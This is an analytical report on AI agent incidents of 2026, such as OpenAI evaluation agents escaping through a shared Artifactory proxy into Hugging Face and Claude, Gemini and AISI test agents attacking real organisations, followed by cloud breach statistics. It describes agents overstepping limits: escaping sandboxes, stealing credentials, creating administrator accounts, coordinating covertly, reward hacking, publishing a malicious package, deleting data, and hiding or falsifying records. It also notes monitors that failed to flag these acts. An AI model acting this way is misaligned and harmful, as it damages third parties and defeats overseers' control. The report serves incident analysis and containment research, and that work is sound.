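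When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned of its agents' role through the separate attack on its own systems. Unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identities set off an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37. The agents read the 956 secrets and took over the node in the five and a half hours between.

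On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. This was 12 days after agents got online through the rebuilt proxy, and 55 days after the first internet access through the old one.

OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and took Artifactory out of the agents' environment. It required microVMs and at first blocked all outbound traffic. By 25 July it had stopped training and running the research model, and a longer redesign followed.

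OpenAI says, with hindsight, that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they had let the run continue.

### Did the models fail, or did the containment?

The rival explanation is that the important failure was in the models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment here means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, within the limits they set.

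Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This may be partly because an agent that cannot finish spends more time looking. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

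Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designer did not intend. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the infrastructure both increased during training runs that contributed to the incident.

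Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal test solutions. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate valid flags, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to defeat this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

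The evidence on the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence on events. The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, but did not have time to check the results in detail. According to this classification, around 60% were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and roughly 30% for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators also found that many agents acknowledged the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such refusals were very rare.

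The missing production safeguards mattered too. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. As a crude estimate, the same reduction would have cut the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to about seven. That might still have been enough, since a single agent found both the leaked tokens and the file-disclosure flaw. But the estimate doesn't account for how much the agents depended on each other, and a smaller group might never have built the message board.

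All this explains why so many agents tried to get out, but not why they succeeded. A company that wants to measure dangerous abilities has to remove some safeguards, and it uses a sandbox because the model may then misbehave. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that designers of sandboxes have long assumed that someone will break them, and that a networked component every agent could reach was simply bad design.

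### The layer at fault at each stage

| Date | What the agents did | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left messages in Artifactory | Supporting service misused |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Supporting service defeated |
| 26 June | Became administrators of Artifactory | Supporting service defeated |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory | Supporting service defeated |
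| 9 July | Gained root on the parent virtual machine | Isolation boundary defeated, if the cause was a flaw |
| 11–13 July | Spread through Hugging Face | Management component misused (credentials) |
| 13 July | Stole Artifactory's signing key | Supporting service defeated |
| 19 July | Forged administrator access to Artifactory | Supporting service misused |
| 19 July | Gained root on a worker node | Isolation boundary defeated |
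| 19 July | Took over a cluster and read stored secrets | Management component misused |

For the Hugging Face intrusion as a whole, the first code is Artifactory and the second is misused credentials. The evidence strongly supports the damage claim, because the agents used credentials they found along the way to move from one dataset worker to several clusters. It also strongly supports the detection claim, because OpenAI had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, and no one closed the route even after correct alarms in June and July.

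The claim about entry depends on how one classifies Artifactory. It checked credentials, issued tokens and decided which requests to fulfil, all of which are management functions. It could also influence what OpenAI's machines ran. On 9 July an agent replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's storage with its own, although OpenAI found no sign that any workload used the substitute. These powers put Artifactory closer to the management layer than to a plain mirror.

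However, the agents got online on 8 July by making Artifactory forward their requests, and a mirror with no management functions could have had the same flaw. Someone who regards the proxy as an opening in the network barrier would classify the first failure as a breach of the isolation boundary, which would make the case count against the entry claim.

### Would one repair have been enough?

Every sandbox had permission to contact Artifactory, so a stronger sandbox would not have stopped the agents. OpenAI removed the shared credential before the restart, but agents still built the new message board using only the access they needed to install packages.

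Fixing a single flaw would probably have delayed the agents only briefly. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight separate flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI had already tried fixing the flaws it knew about, and the agents found another way through almost immediately.

Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended the agents' control of Artifactory two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI paused its evaluations in early July, and the agents got out again soon after the restart. To keep the agents contained, a pause would have had to last until staff understood the message board and removed the route to the internet.

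Leaving out the impossible tasks would have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat, but those tasks aren't always easy to identify in advance. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Some agents would still have looked for shortcuts on tasks that were merely hard.

Hugging Face could have blocked this intrusion by fixing the flaws in its dataset processing, and reduced the damage by giving its workers narrower permissions. Neither change would have contained the agents, because they had already reached the internet and could have looked for another target.

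The most promising single repair was to cut Artifactory's connection to the internet and stock it in advance with the packages the tasks needed. Even if agents had then taken over the proxy, they could not have used it to get online, whichever flaw they exploited. They could still have exchanged messages and attacked OpenAI's internal systems. The load balancers they created on 19 July suggest they might eventually have opened another route to the internet, so OpenAI would still have needed to notice them in the extra time.

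## What failed in the other AI agent incidents of 2026?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in a shared proxy to get online. In most of the other AI agent incidents of 2026, the agents already had internet access, which somebody had either left on by mistake or provided on purpose. Some press coverage treated these cases as breakouts too. Only one of them reportedly involved an agent escaping a sandbox, and nobody has explained how it escaped.

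### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic checked whether its own Claude models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

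All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several AI developers. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines to retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither noticed until the July review.

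The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real company's website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the fictional machines, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

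Claude Mythos 5 harmed a real company that it had not sought out. The exercise included instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The model published a malicious package under that name, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to get further into that company's systems.

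In the third incident, an internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application. It stopped after determining that the account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise.

The first code for all three incidents is a boundary left open by configuration, because no model needed to break out of a sandbox and none took over an orchestrator or a proxy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything".

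The models did use credentials to extend their access once they were online, which partly supports the damage claim. But these credentials belonged to the victims, whose defences were poor. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The incidents show how easily an agent can enter a badly protected company, but they are much weaker evidence about the credentials inside the systems meant to contain it.

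### The incident that the first review missed

Anthropic's July review overlooked a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems during another test from the same evaluator, after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, and disclosed it in September.

The transcripts of the January run had existed all along, unlike the logs Microsoft's customers were missing in 2024, but Anthropic's search did not find them. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had an AI agent look for the relevant runs, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from machines that also turned out to have internet access. The figure of 141,006 therefore counted only the runs that Anthropic believed could have got online. A mistaken belief about which machines were online had also caused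 the incidents themselves. Network traffic records would have been a safer basis for choosing what to review, because they show which machines made connections, whether or not anyone intended them to.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

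This is much better evidence than the first review, but it still depends on the second stage recognising an attack. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. The large search did catch that incident, but it might miss one where another model's reasoning is more convincing.

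Raftari (2026) compares the year's incidents in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* and concludes that an audit can be no more credible than its coverage. A clean result is weak evidence unless the company can show that its transcripts are complete and that its search would have found what it was looking for.

Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The six runs that Anthropic found in July were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and a 1% sample about a 6% chance. If a sample did include one, reviewers would still have had to notice that something was wrong.

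The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. A review months later could only establish what had happened.

The January incident also adds to the evidence for the detection claim from the other three, the first of which happened in April. If somebody had noticed the January run at the time and checked the evaluator's other tests for the same mistake, the later incidents might not have happened.

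Some of OpenAI's transcripts contained false entries. Anthropic's have an advantage in this respect, because Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done.

### AISI's decision to allow internet access

AISI's network was set up as its staff had intended. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access to let them download tools and to match the access a human attacker would have. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out.

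AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise hacking. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI has found no evidence that any of this caused real harm, but admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

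AISI's agents didn't need stolen credentials for this because they could open their own accounts. They could also cooperate, even though each was supposed to be working alone. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had done much the same through Artifactory, but AISI's agents left their messages on another company's site, so AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what they had left.

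On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. OpenAI, by contrast, let its run continue after an alarm in June.

The response to the alarm was quick, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. General network monitoring, rather than a system designed to watch the test, caught it partly by luck, because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that never met those restrictions might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI thinks monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

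If each run used one model, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, included unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006 is far lower, but the two rates measure different things. Every AISI agent had open access, and AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of its agents also had a faulty prompt that made the task appear unsolvable within its intended scope.

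AISI chose to leave a boundary open, having considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. It says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

### Gemini and Meta

Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026, also during a capture-the-flag test run by Irregular (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The fictional target again had the same name as a real company. In one case the model guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Irregular said the model was not supposed to have internet access and that the same underlying problem had affected other developers' models.

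There is much less evidence on Gemini than on Claude. Raftari could find no technical report from Google and relied on statements that Google and Irregular gave to Reuters and The Guardian. The public does not know which companies were involved, which version of Gemini Google was testing, or how long the model had access. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information, but no independent assessment supports this. Raftari declined to assume that the cause was the same as in Anthropic's cases. Irregular's statement to Sabin is good evidence that it was, though Irregular has an interest in presenting the incidents as one problem that it has now fixed.

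Google did not announce the incident until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) relays Google's explanation that this was "mistaken identity", not misalignment, because the model stopped each time. Stopping probably limited the harm, but by then the model had already entered another company's system with a password it had guessed or a credential it had no right to use.

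It is also unclear who first noticed the incidents. Irregular says the developers involved learned of them in late July, about two months after Gemini's test and around the time Anthropic alerted Irregular to its own incidents. The most likely explanation is that nobody noticed the May incidents until Anthropic's review prompted a search.

Less is known about the internal Meta model that, according to Charnock and colleagues, got online through a misconfigured sandbox. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the model hacked a real company during a safety test, and press reports link this test to Irregular as well. The Next Web interprets all the incidents as a supply-chain problem, in which several developers bought evaluations from one supplier and inherited the same mistake. On that view, the incidents are poor evidence that models from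 different companies are independently finding ways to escape.

### WorkOS and an unexplained escape

In October, an AI agent entered a sales tool belonging to WorkOS, a software company. In its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, the company at first attributed the intrusion to an attacker using AI-assisted hacking software. A security researcher then came forward. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the researcher had been running hacking benchmarks with ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration tests, when the agent escaped its sandbox.

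WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's records against WorkOS's own logs. The match is good evidence of whose agent it was, but the victim's logs cannot show how the agent left a sandbox somewhere else. Bot Mutiny, citing BleepingComputer, notes that neither WorkOS nor the researcher has publicly explained the escape, so the first failure is unknown. The agent may have exploited a flaw in the sandbox, or it may equally have found an open connection, as Claude and Gemini did, which people might also call an escape.

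WorkOS has been more open about its own mistakes. The sales tool should not have been reachable from the internet. It accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines, and it did not limit how fast anyone could request records. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but not this one. The second code is misuse of a management component because the agent got in with a credential, even though it was guessable.

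The company's monitoring also missed the agent for five days. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, but only after the agent had finished copying records in bulk. An earlier alarm could have prevented the copying. This case supports the detection claim more clearly than the Capital One case, because the Capital One thief copied files on the first known day.

### How the incidents compare

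| Incident | First failure | What gave the agent reach | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, January | Boundary left open by mistake | Unclear | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Boundary left open by mistake | Weak security at a company with the fictional target's name | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Boundary left open by mistake | A malicious package, then a victim's leaked credentials | Anthropic, in its July review |
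| Anthropic's internal model | Boundary left open by mistake | Exposed credentials and a flaw in a company's application | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Gemini, May | Boundary left open by mistake | A guessed password and credentials from a public repository | Unclear, but Irregular says developers knew by late July |
| Meta's internal model | Boundary left open by mistake | Unclear | Unclear |
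| AISI, July | Boundary left open by choice | Open internet access and accounts the agents created | AISI, when general monitoring flagged traffic through Tor |
| WorkOS, October | Unknown | A predictable credential on an exposed tool | A WorkOS employee, who saw unusually heavy use |

There is no public record, in any of these cases, of a monitor built for the test stopping an agent while it ran. AISI came closest, with a monitor meant for another purpose.

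### Does an open route count as a management failure?

Arguably it does, since writing and applying network rules is the management layer's job. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A platform without such a check arguably lacks a part it should have. On this view, seven of the eight incidents in the table began with a management failure, and the entry's claim looks very strong.

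The problem with this argument is clearest at AISI, where the management layer gave the agents the access AISI had decided to give them. Calling that a failure of the management layer would mean counting any unwise decision by an operator as one too.

It is less clear what failed in the tests at Irregular, partly because the published explanations do not quite agree. Anthropic refers to both a "misconfiguration", which suggests that somebody chose the wrong setting, and a "misunderstanding", which suggests that the setting may have matched only one company's idea of the test. Irregular's statement that the internet access was unintentional fits a misconfiguration. However, a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards for tests that normally had internet access, which fits a misunderstanding.

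On either reading, nothing published shows that management software failed to apply a correct rule, so these cases stay under "left open".

A separate category is also useful because these incidents need a different remedy. Somebody had to test whether the connection was open or reconsider whether it should be. A better hypervisor would not have helped, since no agent attacked one, and a more secure orchestrator would still have provided the same connection. These cases therefore give some support to the argument that better sandboxes would leave most of the problem unsolved, though they do not support the entry claim itself.

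The number of rows in each category should not carry much weight, because six of the eight rows come from tests by one evaluator, if the reports about Meta are right. Judging that evaluator's mistake and AISI's decision differently would change how seven of the eight rows are classified.

### Anthropic's second thoughts about alignment

In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models in their prompt that they were offline, and they seemed to treat the real systems they found as part of the exercise. By 31 August Anthropic was blaming both operations and alignment. In September it conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

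Anthropic now describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even if doing so could cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and changed what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the run without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore interpret the clues, but something about being in the middle of the task led it to discount them.

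Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The internal research model stopped on its own in the original incident, which seemed reassuring, but it did not stop in most of the reruns. This is a reason for caution about Gemini too, because Google's defence rests on the model having stopped three times, and without similar reruns nobody can tell how reliably it would stop again.

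Newer models may be somewhat less likely to take harmful actions. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in simulated tests the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

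Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Alignment helps explain why the open connection led to break-ins and deleted records, since a more careful model might have reported the mistake and stopped. But Anthropic had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the tests, and it admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, little except the judgement of the model being tested could prevent an attack.

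## What can breach counts tell us about the weaker layer?

The cases described so far cannot show how often each layer fails. Broader assessments by government agencies and security companies list many stolen credentials and unpatched applications but hardly any broken isolation boundaries. However, an intruder with a working password does not need to attack the boundary, so there may be few recorded breaks only because few people tried.

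### The NSA's classification of cloud weaknesses

In *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (January 2020), the US National Security Agency (NSA) sorted cloud weaknesses into four classes. It rated misconfiguration as widespread and easy to exploit, poor access control as widespread but somewhat harder to exploit, and shared-tenancy vulnerabilities as rare and requiring great skill to exploit. Shared-tenancy vulnerabilities are flaws in the hypervisors, container software and processors that separate cloud customers, so they correspond closely to flaws in the isolation boundary. The fourth class, supply chain vulnerabilities, can affect either layer.

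The ratings seem to support the entry claim, but they are expert judgements illustrated with examples, not measurements. They also describe how common each weakness is, which may differ from how often intruders use it. Misconfiguration could be widespread and still cause few serious breaches if most mistakes expose nothing valuable.

The NSA said only advanced attackers could exploit hypervisor flaws, because finding and using them was difficult and expensive. It also noted that nobody had reported an isolation compromise in any major cloud platform, although researchers had demonstrated escapes from hypervisors and containers.

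Both points are weaker now. In 2021 the Azurescape researchers gained control of other customers' containers in Microsoft's cloud, though they needed to exploit a management flaw as well as escape a container. In Trail of Bits' test in August 2026, an AI model escaped from a common type of virtual machine three times, after hours of work rather than months.

Attackers have also become more interested in hypervisors. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes criminals who encrypt a hypervisor's storage, which locks every virtual machine on it at once. However, attackers can attack a hypervisor platform without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a China-linked espionage group that used valid credentials to enter VMware's management server. The group then cloned virtual machines that held passwords and identity data, and read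 the clones while they were switched off to avoid alerts. Under the coding rule, this is misuse of a management component.

### How intrusions begin

Google reports twice a year on intrusions into systems that customers run on its cloud. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers the second half of 2025. Google warns that the data are a subset of what it observed and may not represent all customers. The report gives separate figures for cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, where victims used cloud services from various companies.

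Mandiant's annual report covers the more than 500,000 hours the company spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025. The report counts a case as a cloud compromise if the intruder got into the victim's cloud environment.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the largest sample, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the data, including police forces, insurers and security companies. The sample includes breaches both inside and outside the cloud.

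| Sample | Credentials or identity | Software flaws | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud customers, second half of 2025 | 27.2% | 44.5% | 21.0% |
| Mandiant's cloud cases, second half of 2025 | 83% | 2% | 7% |
| Mandiant's cloud cases, all of 2025 | 85% (five categories added together) | 6% | Not listed separately |
| Verizon's breaches of all kinds, November 2024 to October 2025 | 13% | 31% | Left out |

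The first two rows come from the same report and cover the same six months, yet software flaws account for 44.5% of the Google Cloud cases and 2% of Mandiant's. Both figures could be right, because the samples contain different attackers and victims. The Google Cloud cases include criminals who look for unpatched applications and use them to mine cryptocurrency. Mandiant's cases come from organisations that called in investigators, and almost a third involved someone tricking an employee by phone, email or similar means.

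Mandiant and Verizon also label causes differently. Mandiant's "identity" category covers compromised suppliers and malicious insiders as well as stolen passwords. Stolen passwords alone started only 21% of its cloud cases in the second half of the year. Verizon's 13% covers only the abuse of credentials. If Verizon added phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%), in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story, the total would be about 35%, slightly more than the share for software flaws. Whether identity or software flaws rank first therefore depends on how broadly the analyst defines identity.

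Verizon also found credential abuse much more often across whole breaches than as the first step. The full edition of Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that intruders abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method it compared. This figure supports the damage claim better than the entry claim because it includes credentials that intruders found during the breach. It doesn't show how far they would have got without those credentials.

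All three publishers sell security services. Google also has an interest in showing that its own infrastructure withstood attacks and that its default settings work. Verizon has many contributors, so its results depend less on one company's customers, but several of those contributors are also security vendors.

Mandiant's figures also bear on the detection claim. Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of its 2025 investigations. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%, often by demanding a ransom. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, but for espionage the median was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy tool, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered these intrusions, they could no longer establish how the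 intruders had got in.

### Which layer do these categories describe?

None of these reports sorts breaches by layer. Most of the software flaws in Google's figures were in applications that customers had installed, such as websites built with the React framework. These applications are workloads, like the marimo notebook, so their flaws don't count against either layer.

Misconfiguration is also ambiguous, because it can mean an open boundary or a badly protected store of keys. Verizon's chart of first steps leaves out breaches that began with an error or with an insider's misuse of access, so it omits many misconfigurations.

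None of the charts has a separate category for broken isolation boundaries. An analyst would probably have put any such break under software flaws or "other". So although the reports contain plenty of evidence that intruders exploit credentials, they contain no comparable figure for escapes.

### Counting flaws instead of breaches

Flaws are easier to sort by layer than breaches, because each flaw belongs to a particular piece of software. NanoVMs' *Last Year in Container Security* counts 16 container escapes published in 2025 and early 2026. Half were in container runtimes such as runC, and the rest in orchestrators and similar software. That suggests a fairly even split between the layers, but the sample is small, and NanoVMs sells an alternative to containers.

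NanoVMs found no escapes through the kernel in that period. The kernel flaw Dirty Frag became public a few months later, so the absence of kernel flaws from one year's list did not mean the next year's would have none.

*A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025) distinguished 47 categories and 11 attack vectors, according to *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (Sroor, Das and colleagues, 2025). This classification can help operators find types of flaw they have overlooked. It cannot show which layer is weaker in practice, because one category may contain a single obscure bug and another a mistake that thousands of operators make.

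Flaws in cloud companies' own services are harder to count. A company can often fix such a flaw without asking customers to install anything, so the flaw may never appear in the standard vulnerability lists. Researchers set up the Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database to record these flaws, but it can include only the ones made public.

### Why the counts mislead

An attack enters Verizon's data only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, and the details reached a contributor and met Verizon's standards. In an appendix to the full report, Verizon therefore warns readers not to treat its percentages as probabilities. For example, ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches, but that does not mean an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack. Verizon's margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, accounts for random variation but not for bias in which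 breaches Verizon hears about.

This filter may hide failures of the boundary more often than failures of the management layer. Anyone who scans the internet can find a console with no password, and intruders may leave an obvious cryptocurrency miner running on it. Hypervisors often cannot run standard detection software, which Mandiant calls a blind spot. An intruder who takes over a hypervisor may therefore be less likely to be counted.

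Breach counts also omit failed attempts. In an invented example, 1,000 attackers try stolen or guessed credentials against the management layer and 50 succeed, while ten try to escape from a virtual machine and five succeed. The management layer accounts for 50 of the 55 breaches, or 91%, even though it stopped 95% of the attempts against it and the virtual machine boundary stopped only half. To compare the strength of the layers, an analyst would need to know how many people attacked each one, which none of the three companies publishes.

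Counts of flaws have a different problem, which is that they include many flaws engineers fix before any criminal uses them. Azurescape and IngressNightmare were serious, but neither is known to have caused a breach, so they belong only in a count of flaws. A cloud company can also update its hypervisors centrally, whereas each customer has to correct its own permissions.

Verizon's data suggest that this difference can be large. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be using. Companies that supply other businesses took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts. The two figures come from different samples, but if the pattern is general, it is a real disadvantage of the management layer rather than a fault in the statistics, because an intruder has much longer to find and use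 the mistake.

### What would happen if one layer became perfect?

Human intruders usually prefer the easiest route that works. If an operator closes it, some will give up and others will use the next easiest.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 breaches in a year, 90 through the management layer and 10 through the isolation boundary. Engineers then make the management layer perfect. Of the 90 intruders who would have used it, 30 give up and 60 get through the isolation boundary instead. That leaves 70 breaches, so perfecting the layer that accounted for 90% of breaches reduced the total by only 30%.

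More generally, let *s* be a layer's share of breaches and *r* the fraction of its intruders who would succeed by another route if that layer were perfect. Perfecting the layer prevents a fraction *s*(1 − *r*) of all breaches, which here is 0.9 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.3. We can estimate *s* from a breach count, but the count contains no information about *r*.

The management layer is still the better one to repair first in this example. Perfecting the boundary would have prevented at most ten breaches, and fewer if some of those intruders could have used a stolen password instead. Repairing the management layer would have prevented fewer than ten only if more than 80 of the 90 intruders who came through it could have broken through the boundary instead.

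Once the management layer is perfect, however, the boundary accounts for all 70 remaining breaches. Strengthening the boundary would have prevented at most ten breaches before the first repair and could prevent 70 after it. An operator who has already removed stray credentials and locked the consoles should therefore not use an industry-wide count to justify delaying work on the sandbox.

The calculation assumes that each intruder has to defeat only one layer. If an attack depends on failures in both, as Azurescape did, repairing either layer is enough to stop it.

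Google's figures are the closest thing to real evidence of substitution. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* reports that in the first half of 2025, 47.1% of intrusions began with weak or missing credentials, 29.4% with misconfigurations and 11.8% with exposed interfaces. All three shares fell in the second half, while the share for software flaws rose from 2.9% to 44.5%. Google thinks its safer default settings may have closed the easy routes and driven attackers to harder ones.

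Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), an informal post by someone who worked on the report, cautions that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct" where others might credit AI with finding more zero-days.

A change in how breaches were categorized may explain some of the rise. Google uses the 2.9% figure both for all software flaws and for remote code execution alone, which lets an outsider run programs on the victim's machine. If the earlier figure covered only the narrower category, the true rise was smaller.

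Shares can also fall while the number of cases rises. The smallest samples that would produce Google's percentages are 34 intrusions in the first half of the year and 81 in the second. If those were the actual numbers, credential cases would have risen from 16 to 22 and misconfiguration cases from 10 to 17. Attackers would then have added a new route without abandoning the old ones. Larger samples would also fit the percentages, so this is only a possibility, but it shows why case counts are needed to tell whether attackers replaced one route with another.

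The attackers switched to customers' applications, and Google says its core infrastructure was not breached. Even if Google's explanation is right, the figures do not show what intruders would do if the isolation boundary were the only obstacle left.

### Do records of human criminals apply to AI agents?

A contained agent already has its operator's permission to run code, which most criminals have to work to be able to do. Statistics on how attackers first get in are therefore the least relevant part of the record. For example, voice phishing started 23% of the cloud compromises in Mandiant's data for 2025, more than any other method, but an agent in a sandbox doesn't need phishing to get a foothold.

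Malicious insiders are a closer comparison to AI agents, since both start with legitimate access. Insiders were behind 14% of the same cloud compromises. But an insider can often copy data using ordinary permissions, so they have little reason to attack a hypervisor. An agent in a well-designed sandbox has very few permissions to misuse, so it may have to try to break through the barriers that insiders can ignore.

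Human attackers also have limited time. Verizon points out that attackers have to develop exploits and maintain the systems that scan for victims, and can do only so much of this at once. It adds that AI could remove this limit by automating the work.

Suppose a sandbox has ten ways out, each with an independent 5% chance of working. A person with time to try two of them has about a 10% chance of escaping, while an agent that tries all ten has a 40% chance. If the operator closes one route, the agent's chance falls only to 37%. For such an agent, the route criminals use most is no more important than any of the other nine. The agent that Sysdig studied behaved somewhat like this when it looked for several ways out of its container at once.

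Agents can also share what they find. OpenAI's agents did so through Artifactory, and AISI's through GitHub. Criminals cooperate too, and Mandiant found that the median time between one group breaking in and a second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Those groups had mostly arranged the handover beforehand, whereas OpenAI's and AISI's agents found one another's messages without any such plan. If one agent in a large evaluation discovers a flaw in the boundary, the others may not need to rediscover it.

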